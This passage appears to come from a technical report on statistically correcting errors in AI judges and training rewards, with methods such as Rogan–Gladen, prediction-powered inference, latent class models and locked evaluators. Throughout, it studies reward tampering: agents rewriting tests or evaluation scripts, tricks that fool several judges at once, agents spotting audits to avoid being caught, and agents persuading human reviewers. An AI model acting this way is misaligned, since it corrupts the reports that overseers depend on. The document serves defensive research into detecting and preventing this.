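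## Can trusted labels correct the errors?

When epidemiologists suspect a faulty record, their standard remedy is a validation study. They obtain the true value for a subsample, compare it with the record, and use the comparison to correct the results for everyone else. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes a subsample of this kind, taken from within the main study, as the ideal source of information about measurement error. For agents, the true values are trusted labels, such as expert reviews of a few hundred programs, and the record is a judge's verdicts on thousands.

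A correction assumes that some property of the error is the same in the labelled and unlabelled data. Regression calibration, which Keogh and White call the most common method, replaces each recorded value with the average true value among people who have that record. It requires nondifferential error, so they recommend other methods if, for example, people with cancer report their past diet differently from healthy people. For agents, the main risk is that the judge's errors on the labelled outputs of one policy differ from its errors on another policy's outputs.

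### Undoing the judge's errors

A judge's recorded success rate is q = FPR + J × p, where p is the true success rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the judge that passes 90% of real successes and 20% of real failures, J is 0.7. If two policies score 48% and 69% with this judge, their true success rates are (48 − 20) / 0.7 = 40% and (69 − 20) / 0.7 = 70%.

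Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the recorded rate. A chance error of 1 point becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and 10 points when J is 0.1. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about p, and the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

The error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

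[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of judged outputs, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more outputs.

Developers could instead skip the judge and use the labels to measure success directly. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better, assuming that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the Rogan–Gladen estimator has the lower variance only when J is above about 0.71 and the true success rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. With J at 0.8, the success rate must be between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was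 accurate enough there, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Measuring the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not estimate the TPR or FPR. It subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample from its score on everything else:

estimated success = pass rate on unlabelled outputs − (pass rate on labelled outputs − true success rate on labelled outputs).

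Suppose a judge passes 60% of a policy's unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 200 labelled outputs, it passes 62%, but only 52% of the sample are real successes. The judge overstates the success rate by 10 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labelled success rate and uses the judge only to correct for chance differences in the sample. In the example, the judge's pass rate was 2 points higher on the labelled outputs than on the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly too easy. PPI++ multiplies this gap by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance, and subtracts the result from the labelled success rate. With λ = 0.625, the estimate is 52 − 0.625 × 2 = 50.75%. As J falls to 0, the best λ also falls to 0, and the estimate then depends only on the labels.

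In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ matches the most efficient estimator possible for success-or-failure outcomes. The table applies their formulas to a policy that succeeds half the time, with 200 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts. Each entry is the margin of error of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

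| Judge | J | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, FPR 5% | 0.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| TPR 90%, FPR 30% | 0.6 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| TPR 60%, FPR 40% | 0.2 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

An excellent judge more than halves the margin whichever correction the developers choose. With a poor judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is almost useless, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ gains almost nothing.

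PPI works for any pattern of judge errors, including those that tampering causes, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study. If they are not, the Rogan–Gladen estimator may do better. Suppose developers take the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% and collect trusted labels on an easy benchmark, where 75% of attempts succeed. The judge passes 0.9 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 75% of attempts, so its average error is zero. On a harder benchmark, where 50% succeed, it passes 60%. PPI would leave the 60% uncorrected, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator would correctly give (60 − 30) / 0.6 = 50%. Lee and colleagues confirm this advantage in simulations where the labelled and unlabelled data have different success rates but the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both.

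### Calibrating a continuous score

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and turning the score into pass or fail discards information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected true score. The curve can never fall as the judge score rises. It can also account for answer length, since judges often favour long answers. The method then corrects the result much as PPI does, by adding the average remaining error on the labelled examples.

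The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five policies. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of policies correctly and cost one-fourteenth as much as labelling everything. Nominal 95% intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But because the trusted labels also came from a language model, the experiment shows how well a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive one, and it could not detect mistakes the two shared.

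Landesberg and Narayan learned the curve from one policy and checked it on the other four. It remained accurate for a copy of the original policy, one with a larger model and one with a different prompt. The fourth policy gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and the curve overrated them by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the policy still ranked last.

A separate experiment compared score calibration with the Rogan–Gladen estimator on 9,999 pairs of answers, using a judge whose J averaged 0.41. When the labelled and test data had the same mix of outcomes, the typical error was 0.004 for calibration and 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen was more accurate when the mixes differed. When one side was preferred in 30% or 70% of the labelled data, compared with 51% of the test data, calibration was off by 0.14 and Rogan–Gladen by less than 0.01 on average.

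Developers who can label a random sample of current outputs should therefore prefer PPI++ or score calibration. The Rogan–Gladen estimator suits labels from other outputs, provided that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on those outputs as on the current ones.

### When labels from the old policy correct the new one

Reusing old labels is tempting because a release may come every few weeks and expert reviews are slow. With the Rogan–Gladen estimator, this transported calibration gives

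estimated p_new = (q_new − FPR_old) / J_old.

The new policy's score is q_new = FPR_old + J_old × p_new + δ, where δ is the part of the score that comes from the change in error rates. Substituting this into the estimator gives

estimated p_new − p_new = δ / J_old.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* proves that transported calibration removes the shrinkage caused by a fixed judge but enlarges the differential error, because it divides that error by a number below 1.

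In the earlier example, the new policy has a true success rate of 45% but scores 57%, while the old policy's true success rate and score are both 50%. Correcting with the old policy's FPR of 0.1 and J of 0.8 gives the new policy an estimated success rate of (0.57 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5875. This is 13.75 points too high, which equals δ / J_old = 0.11 / 0.8. The raw scores showed a 7-point gain instead of the true 5-point loss, an error of 12 points, so the correction makes the comparison worse.

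It could not have done otherwise, because correcting both policies with the same error rates cancels the FPR and leaves

corrected difference = raw difference / J_old.

When J_old is above 0, the corrected difference always has the same sign as the raw one. If the raw comparison ranks the wrong policy higher, transported calibration widens that policy's lead (to 8.75 points in the example). The method helps when δ is close to zero, especially if the true difference is large, because there is then more shrinkage to undo. It raised the average error about fivefold on the 20 pairs of coding agents, where the differences were often small and the judges' J was low.

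*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in a comparison of two language models on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
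| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a confident mistake much larger, roughly by dividing −12.7 by 0.38. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval excluded the true lead. Fiedler concludes that when J is this low, developers should weaken their claims whichever estimator they use.

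PPI++ cannot avoid the problem by using labels from another model. Fiedler shows that with such labels, PPI++ is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Checking that J is similar for both models is not enough either. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 8.9 points. This can happen when a judge is more lenient towards both the successes and the failures of one model. If the judge's TPR and FPR are both 10 points higher for the new policy, J is unchanged but δ is 10 points.

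Transported calibration can fail under tampering even when the judge starts out perfect. In the worked training example, correcting the score with error rates from before training would leave it at 80%, although true success is 30%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would return the correct 30% if it used error rates from fresh labels.

### Correcting rewards during training

The same formula can correct individual rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes reward noise with a table that gives, for each true reward, the probability of observing each possible reward. If the table is known, an agent can learn from a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the table to continuous rewards and to noise strong enough to change which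 policy is best.

For a judge that gives 1 or 0, the surrogate is

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the corrected reward is 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29 for a fail. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

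*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction of this type for language models. One reason to want it is that extra computing power may not overcome the noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small models by adding random errors to the rewards and generating more answers per question, and the loss in accuracy persisted.

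El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, turned the correction into a full training procedure:

1. Set aside 20% of the training questions, which have known correct answers.
2. Corrupt half of those answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code.
3. Run the judge on all of them and count its errors to estimate the TPR and FPR.
4. Train on the remaining questions. For each one, generate several answers, correct their rewards with the formula, subtract the group's average and update the policy.

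Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the correction. The researchers therefore either used Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, or divided by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without judge errors.

With Dr. GRPO, correction improved accuracy on school mathematics problems in all four combinations of two small language models and two reward models. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points, with the largest from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the two language models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

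Some of the gains may not come from removing noise. In a test with artificial errors, one model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but 65.7% with perfect ones. In Dr. GRPO, correcting the rewards and subtracting the average amounts to multiplying the original learning signal by 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which could help even without noise. Variation between runs may also explain some of the gains. The paper's argument implies that standard GRPO should learn the same thing with or without the simple correction, but one such pair of runs reached 72.8% and 76.5%.

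The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and that this chance does not change during training. Tampering violates both assumptions. If the judge above always passed tampered answers, each would earn a corrected reward of 1.14, while a correct answer would earn 1 on average. The uncorrected rewards are 1 and 0.9, so the correction widens tampering's advantage from 0.10 to 0.14. This problem would not show up in the calibration data, whose wrong answers contain only ordinary mistakes, such as altered numbers or added bugs.

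El Mansouri and colleagues suggest updating the error rates during training. This would correct the policy's average score but not what it learns. The formula gives tampered and honest passes on a question the same reward, which is higher than the reward for an honest failure. To discourage tampering, the training signal has to distinguish between answers that received the same verdict.

The logic of PPI suggests that random audits could do this. Suppose developers obtain trusted labels for a random tenth of all episodes and, in those episodes, add ten times the trusted label minus the judge's score to the reward. A tampered failure then earns 1 without an audit and 1 − 10 = −9 with one, which averages to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Honest successes and failures that the judge grades correctly keep their rewards of 1 and 0. The method needs no assumption about the pattern of errors, but rare penalties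 of this size would make training much noisier.

### What a valid audit needs and what it costs

The labels must cover the current policy's outputs, because an audit goes out of date as training changes the policy, and tampering can spread quickly. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy to check whether an old calibration still holds. This is enough to catch a large failure like the unhelpful policy. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 labels measure their average only to within about 10 points, so a policy can pass the check with an error large enough to reverse a close comparison.

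The sample must also be random. Developers may label some kinds of output more often than others if they know each output's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. This can save money when they are looking for tampering. If an agent tampers in 1% of its episodes, a random sample of about 300 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one case. At a tampering rate of 0.1%, the sample must be about 3,000. If tampered episodes always pass and 60% of all episodes pass, labelling only passes reduces the 300 to about 180.

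Comparing two close versions takes many labels too. If each version succeeds about half the time and their results on the same tasks correlate at 0.6, measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 300 tasks, or 600 labels. An AI judge reduces the number of labels needed only slightly. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone, 19.8 with PPI and 14.2 with PPI++. The judge helped less with comparisons than with single scores, partly because two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, leaving fewer differences to detect. Choosing more tasks where the judge's two verdicts differed did not help, and the interval was 15.0 points wide.

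Each audit needs new labels. Checking a training run at 20 points with 300 labels each time would take 6,000 labels, four times the roughly 1,500 that El Mansouri and colleagues used for their one-time calibration on mathematics problems.

Finally, the agent must not influence the labels or predict which episodes people will audit. Suppose the agent in the worked example tampers in half of its ordinary episodes but recognises audits and does not tamper in them. The judge makes no errors in the audited episodes, so PPI subtracts nothing from the recorded 80%, although true success in the ordinary episodes is 30%. Choosing which episodes to audit after they finish prevents this.

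The labels themselves are harder to protect from the agent when they come from people who read its work. Even without interference, two experts agreed on only 89% of the 84 web tasks both reviewed in AgentRewardBench. If an agent learns to persuade expert reviewers that a tenth of its failures are successes, every method in this section will count those failures as successes, however many labels the developers buy.

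## What can be learned when no label is fully trusted?

Without trusted labels, developers have only observed rewards and judges' verdicts. They can still draw conclusions from these records, but only if they assume something about the errors, such as how many records are wrong, how large the errors are, or whether they are related.

### Why observed rewards are not enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem with a model called a corrupt-reward decision process. An agent moves between states by taking actions. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

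observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

The corruption function C might leave the reward unchanged in most states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C turns any true reward there into 1. The robot has access to its current state and the observed reward, but not to C or the true reward function R.

The regret of a policy π is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Let M be a set of possible environments and Reg(M, π) the regret of π in the environment where it does worst. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if M allows every true reward function and every corruption function, then for every policy π

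Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π′),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. However cleverly an agent learns, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that has the true reward 1 − R(s) and a different corruption function, chosen to make the observed rewards the same. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one environment, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, and the shower corrupts the observed reward. In the mirror image, the true rewards are swapped and the kitchen corrupts the observed reward. The robot observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower and the rest baking, its average true reward per step is 1 − x in the first environment and x in the mirror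 image. Dividing its time equally guarantees ½ per step, and no policy can guarantee more. People can dismiss the mirror image because they know what showers and cakes are for, which is knowledge the robot's data do not contain.

An agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of trying to maximise it. Everitt and colleagues prove that this may not help, even if at most two states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. If n states might be corrupt, the agent's average regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 for 100 states. The agent settles in a state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

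### Cross-checking and random choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a corrupt reward. Decoupled feedback gives the agent information about one state's reward while it is in another, so it can check rewards against each other. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

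Suppose at most q states give corrupt information. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can get information about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q sources, it can take a majority vote. If q = 2 and there are five sources, at least three are correct and agree. The vote works even if both corrupt sources give the same wrong answer, so the errors do not have to be independent. It can fail if a third source is corrupt. The limit q has to come from outside the data, since an agent whose sources all agree cannot tell whether none of them is corrupt or all are corrupt in the same way.

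These results assume that the corruption function stays fixed, and the paper leaves open what happens when an agent can change it. We could treat the settings of the reward function as part of the state, as in the gridworld with changeable reward parameters. But three of that gridworld's four settings are wrong, so up to three quarters of its states could be corrupt, and a small limit on corruption would be unrealistic.

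If cross-checking is impossible, the agent can use quantilisation, which means choosing at random among options that look good enough. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The agent visits them all, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 0.968, and stays there. If high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to qualify, as the theorem assumes, the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the average true reward is at least 0.94. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward could end up in the corrupt state every time.

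Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to 0.05.

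Quantilisation therefore works only if few high-scoring options are corrupt. This may not be true for coding agents, because there are many ways to rewrite a test file and perhaps only a few ways to fix a difficult bug. The paper describes a similar problem when many policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Its general method chooses among separate sources of reward instead of among policies, but needs too much data and computation to be practical.

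### Inferring error rates from several judges

Epidemiologists have a related problem when a disease has no perfect test. They can use latent class models, which treat the true disease status as a hidden variable and infer it from several imperfect tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes the growing use of these models to estimate how accurate diagnostic tests are.

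The same method can be applied to AI judges. Suppose three judges assess the same outputs, each with J above 0, and their errors are independent given the true outcome. Their verdicts are then correlated only because all three respond to the truth. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives the equations. If p is the true success rate, the covariance between the verdicts of judges j and k is

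c_jk = p(1 − p) × J_j × J_k.

The average product of all three judges' deviations from their own pass rates is

T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃.

Suppose the developers have no labels but observe that each judge passes 48% of outputs, each covariance is 0.1176 and T is 0.0165. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the judges' accuracy and leaves (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)) = 1/6, so the success rate p is 40% or 60%. Since T is positive, p must be 40%. Each J is then √(0.1176 / 0.24) = 0.7, so each judge's false-positive rate is 0.48 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 20% and its true-positive rate is 90%.

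Two judges are not enough, because two pass rates and one covariance cannot determine five unknowns. Requiring J to be above 0 rules out a mirror-image solution like the one in the no-free-lunch proof, in which every success is really a failure and every judge is usually wrong.

The assumption that judges make errors independently is harder to justify. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, and each of two judges passes every success and 20 of the 50 failures. The table compares the case where their errors are unrelated with the case where a trick fools both judges on the same 20 failures.

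| | Independent errors | Same trick fools both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that both judges pass | 50 | 50 |
| Failures that both judges pass | 8 | 20 |
| Outputs on which the judges disagree | 24 | 0 |
| Share of double passes that are real successes | 86% | 71% |

A pass from one judge is correct 50 times out of 70, or 71% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, a pass from the second judge as well raises this to 86%. If the same trick fools both judges, the second pass adds no information, even though it looks like confirmation.

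The latent class model makes the mistake worse. If the trick also fools a third judge, all three pass the same 70 outputs and reject the same 30. The equations then give a success rate of 70% and a J of 1 for every judge. The model groups outputs by the judges' agreement, so it counts outputs that use the trick as successes. This is an inference from the equations, but training against a panel of judges rewards an agent for finding tricks that fool all of them.

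In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models from different companies made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Medical tests can also share errors, and ignoring this can bias the estimates, as Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) note in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. According to Keddie and colleagues, researchers cannot always tell whether their tests are dependent.

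Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less informative. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, with ten ratings per answer. On a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard latent class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

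Adding a parameter for the correlation between ratings raised the coverage of these intervals to 90% on the balanced benchmark. But if a judge gives the same verdict every time, repeating the ratings cannot reveal its error rates, so this remedy would not expose a trick that always fools the judge. When Zhang and Martinez extend their model to compare two treatments, they also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both, which rules out differential error.

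### Bounds on the true success rate

Developers who cannot justify assuming independence can look for the range of success rates that fits their data. If nothing limits the judges' errors, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that this range runs from 0% to 100% however many judges are on the panel, because every pattern of verdicts might be equally common among successes and failures. Assuming only that successes tend to get at least as many passes as failures doesn't narrow the range.

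Outside limits on the error rates do narrow it. If the true-positive rate is at least a and the false-positive rate is at most f, a recorded success rate q implies that

(q − f) / (1 − f) ≤ p ≤ q / a.

In the earlier comparison, the old policy scored 50% and the new one 57%. Suppose developers know only that the judge passes at least 90% of successes and at most 30% of failures for each policy. The old policy's true success rate is then between 29% and 56%, and the new one's is between 39% and 63%, so either policy could be better.

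### How much differential error would overturn a conclusion?

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the developers have measured the judge's error rates on the old policy (TPR 90%, FPR 10%) and know that this policy succeeds 50% of the time. They have no labels for the new policy, which the judge passes 57% of the time. If the judge's TPR is still 90%, the new policy's true success rate is (0.57 − FPR) / (0.9 − FPR), where FPR is the judge's unknown false positive rate on the new policy.

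| Assumed FPR for the new policy | Implied true success | Difference from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.8% | +8.8 points |
| 15% | 56.0% | +6.0 points |
| 20% | 52.9% | +2.9 points |
| 24% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 45.0% | −5.0 points |

The apparent improvement disappears at the FPR of 24% calculated earlier. The last row contains the true values from the original example, but the developers can't identify it from the scores, so they have to decide whether a 14-point increase in the FPR is plausible. If the two policies were equally good, the new one could reach an FPR of 24% by rewriting the tests on about 8 of every 100 tasks. The developers should therefore not rely on the comparison unless they can rule out tampering at that rate.

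Greater leniency toward successes could not explain the result by itself. With an FPR of 10%, the judge would need an impossible TPR of 104% to give an equally good policy a score of 57%. Even if the judge passed all of that policy's successes, the FPR would have to be 14% to produce that score.

Sampling error makes the conclusion more fragile. If each policy attempts 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval for the 7-point difference runs from about 2.6 to 11.4 points. An FPR of about 15% would be enough to bring the lower end to zero.

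VanderWeele and Li describe a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which those with low social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 2.22. The study measured support and depression at the same time, so depression may have affected how the mothers described their support. Under the assumptions of VanderWeele and Li's theorem, the effect of depression on these reports would need an odds ratio of at least 1.51 to explain the whole association, but an odds ratio of 1.03 could be enough to bring the lower end of the interval to no effect.

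The assumed error rates cannot come from the scores themselves. The *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* recommends taking them from validation data, earlier research or expert opinion, and using a distribution of plausible values when the right one is uncertain. It also recommends analysing all biases together. In its simulated study of breastfeeding and asthma, correcting one bias at a time left errors of about 50% or more in the estimated effect (on a log scale), while correcting them together left about 5%. Developers who adjust for a lenient judge but ignore how they filtered the data could make the same mistake.

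### When calibration does not cover the agent

Even good error rates may apply to only some of an agent's work. For example, developers may have labels for short attempts but not for long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a protocol from November 2026, returns a set of possible success rates in such cases instead of a single estimate.

It sorts attempts by features such as length, type of task and number of tool calls. Where the calibration data contain both successes and failures and the judge can tell them apart, the protocol corrects the verdicts. For the remaining attempts, it allows any success rate from 0% to 100%. If the covered attempts contribute ν to the overall success rate and the uncovered ones make up a share ρ of all attempts, the true rate lies in

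[ν, ν + ρ].

In the paper's example, ν is 44.5% and ρ is 20%, so the set runs from 44.5% to 64.5% and contains the true rate of 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to long ones gives 43.1%, which is outside the set.

The protocol assumes that the judge's errors are nondifferential among attempts with the same features. Tampering breaks this assumption unless the features record it. In the worked training example, an agent tampers in half of its episodes and succeeds in 60% of the others. If developers can identify the tampered episodes but have no labels for them, ν is 30% and ρ is 50%, so the set runs from 30% (the truth) to 80% (the recorded score). If developers cannot identify the tampered episodes, they may wrongly treat every episode as covered and confidently estimate 80%. This application to tampering is our inference.

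The sets can also be too wide to be useful. In a simulation with 48 kinds of attempts, 600 calibration labels adequately covered only 21% of the target agent's attempts, and 4,800 covered 80%. The protocol ranks one agent above another only if the first agent's lowest possible success rate exceeds the second's highest, so wide sets often leave the order undecided.

When people can provide trusted labels, the protocol recommends a random audit instead. Its intervals remain valid even when developers check the results repeatedly and stop whenever they like. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every attempt, the protocol's intervals contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of audits, compared with 53.5% for ordinary 95% intervals. This guarantee holds only if the agent stays unchanged, so it does not cover a policy in training. The paper's main results come from partly simulated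 data, and it leaves tests on real agents with live AI judges for future work.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists can also look for bias by testing for an effect that should not exist. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative-control outcome as one that the exposure does not cause but that is subject to the same bias as the outcome of interest. If the exposure still appears to affect it, something is wrong with the study. To detect differential measurement error, the control must share a source of error with the outcome of interest.

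For an agent, a negative-control outcome would be a score that honest work cannot raise, such as a judge's pass rate on the impossible tasks suggested earlier as a check on judges. Suppose a judge passes 10% of the old policy's attempts at these tasks and 30% of the new one's. If the judge passes ordinary failures at the same rates, the developers can use 30% in the sensitivity analysis and correctly conclude that the new policy succeeds 45% of the time.

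But an agent may behave differently on impossible tasks, because it has more reason to tamper when honest work cannot succeed and may recognise the tasks as a test. Suppose the new policy tampers on half of the impossible tasks, which raises its FPR there to 55%. Using that figure for ordinary tasks would put its true success rate at about 6% instead of 45%. Impossible tasks can therefore show that an agent tampers, but not how often it does so on ordinary tasks.

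A negative control is hard to interpret in medicine too. According to *Negative controls*, an unexpected association may come from confounding, selection, measurement error or missing data, and finding no association may mean that opposing biases have cancelled out. The same cancellation could happen if a judge were lenient towards a new agent's impossible coding tasks and strict towards its impossible writing tasks, so that its overall pass rate matched the old agent's.

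Researchers do not appear to have checked a reward channel with anything they called a negative control, but two experiments described earlier use similar logic. Honest work would fail Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests, and the placebo messages in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* had no bearing on the patches being judged. Neither experiment used its results to correct a comparison between policies on ordinary tasks.

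## Can the reward process be built so that actions do not affect its errors?

Well-run medical trials prevent much differential error instead of correcting it afterwards. Their main tool is blinding, which keeps the people who assess outcomes from knowing which treatment each patient received. *Assessing risk of bias* (Luijendijk, Page and colleagues, 2020) uses causal diagrams to show that blinding removes the arrow from the treatment to the recorded outcome. In the street experiment, blinding would have meant placing the record keeper where he could see the pedestrians but not the investigator.

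An objective endpoint, such as death from any cause, also protects the record. Even an assessor who knows the treatment can hardly let that knowledge affect the record, so the arrow from the assessor's expectations to the recorded outcome can be dropped. Examining every patient on the same schedule removes the path treatment → examinations → recorded outcome, which would bias a study if doctors watched statin patients more closely. Following every patient to the end prevents the kind of selection through dropout that occurred in the wasabi trial.

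Developers can copy some of this by running every version of an agent on the same tasks, with the same judges, and hiding which version did the work. But blinding removes only the effect of knowing who did the work. Luijendijk and colleagues warn that side effects can reveal a patient's treatment even when the tablets look identical. An agent's work reveals much more about the agent. The judges of the 35 coding agents saw only patches, yet the judges' errors differed between agents.

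### Locking the evaluator

The nearest thing to an objective endpoint for an agent is a score computed from the finished work by a program the agent cannot alter. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this with agents that had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image recognition and text classification. Each agent worked in a folder that also contained the evaluation script. In one condition, that script computed the score even if the agent had edited it. In another, the score came from a clean copy outside the folder, which removes the causal arrow from the agent's script edits to the score.

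The agents edited the evaluation code in half of the episodes without being told to tamper. These edits compromised the score when the script was open to changes, but never when the clean copy computed the score. Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25–31%. The two language models were small, and the 50% figure is an average over two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script much more often than the other. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as a tampering attempt, whatever its purpose.

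Locking the evaluator blocks only one of the ways an agent can corrupt its reward. Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks could still read the test data during training in every episode, until the researchers blocked access to those files too. *BenchShield* (2026) describes agents on another benchmark that obtained full reward illegitimately even though the program checking their work was isolated from them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable. Neither method can protect a human rater, who has to see an agent's work to judge it.

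### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) presents a method for training an agent that can influence every source of feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer. The supervisor's approval is supposed to account for long-term consequences, so the agent can favour the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead.

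Let s be the current state, a the action the agent performs and k the action it asks about. The supervisor's true approval of k is δ(s, k), and the agent observes a possibly corrupted value d. The version of the method based on policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly, uses the update

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. The update does not credit the action a with the feedback that follows it.

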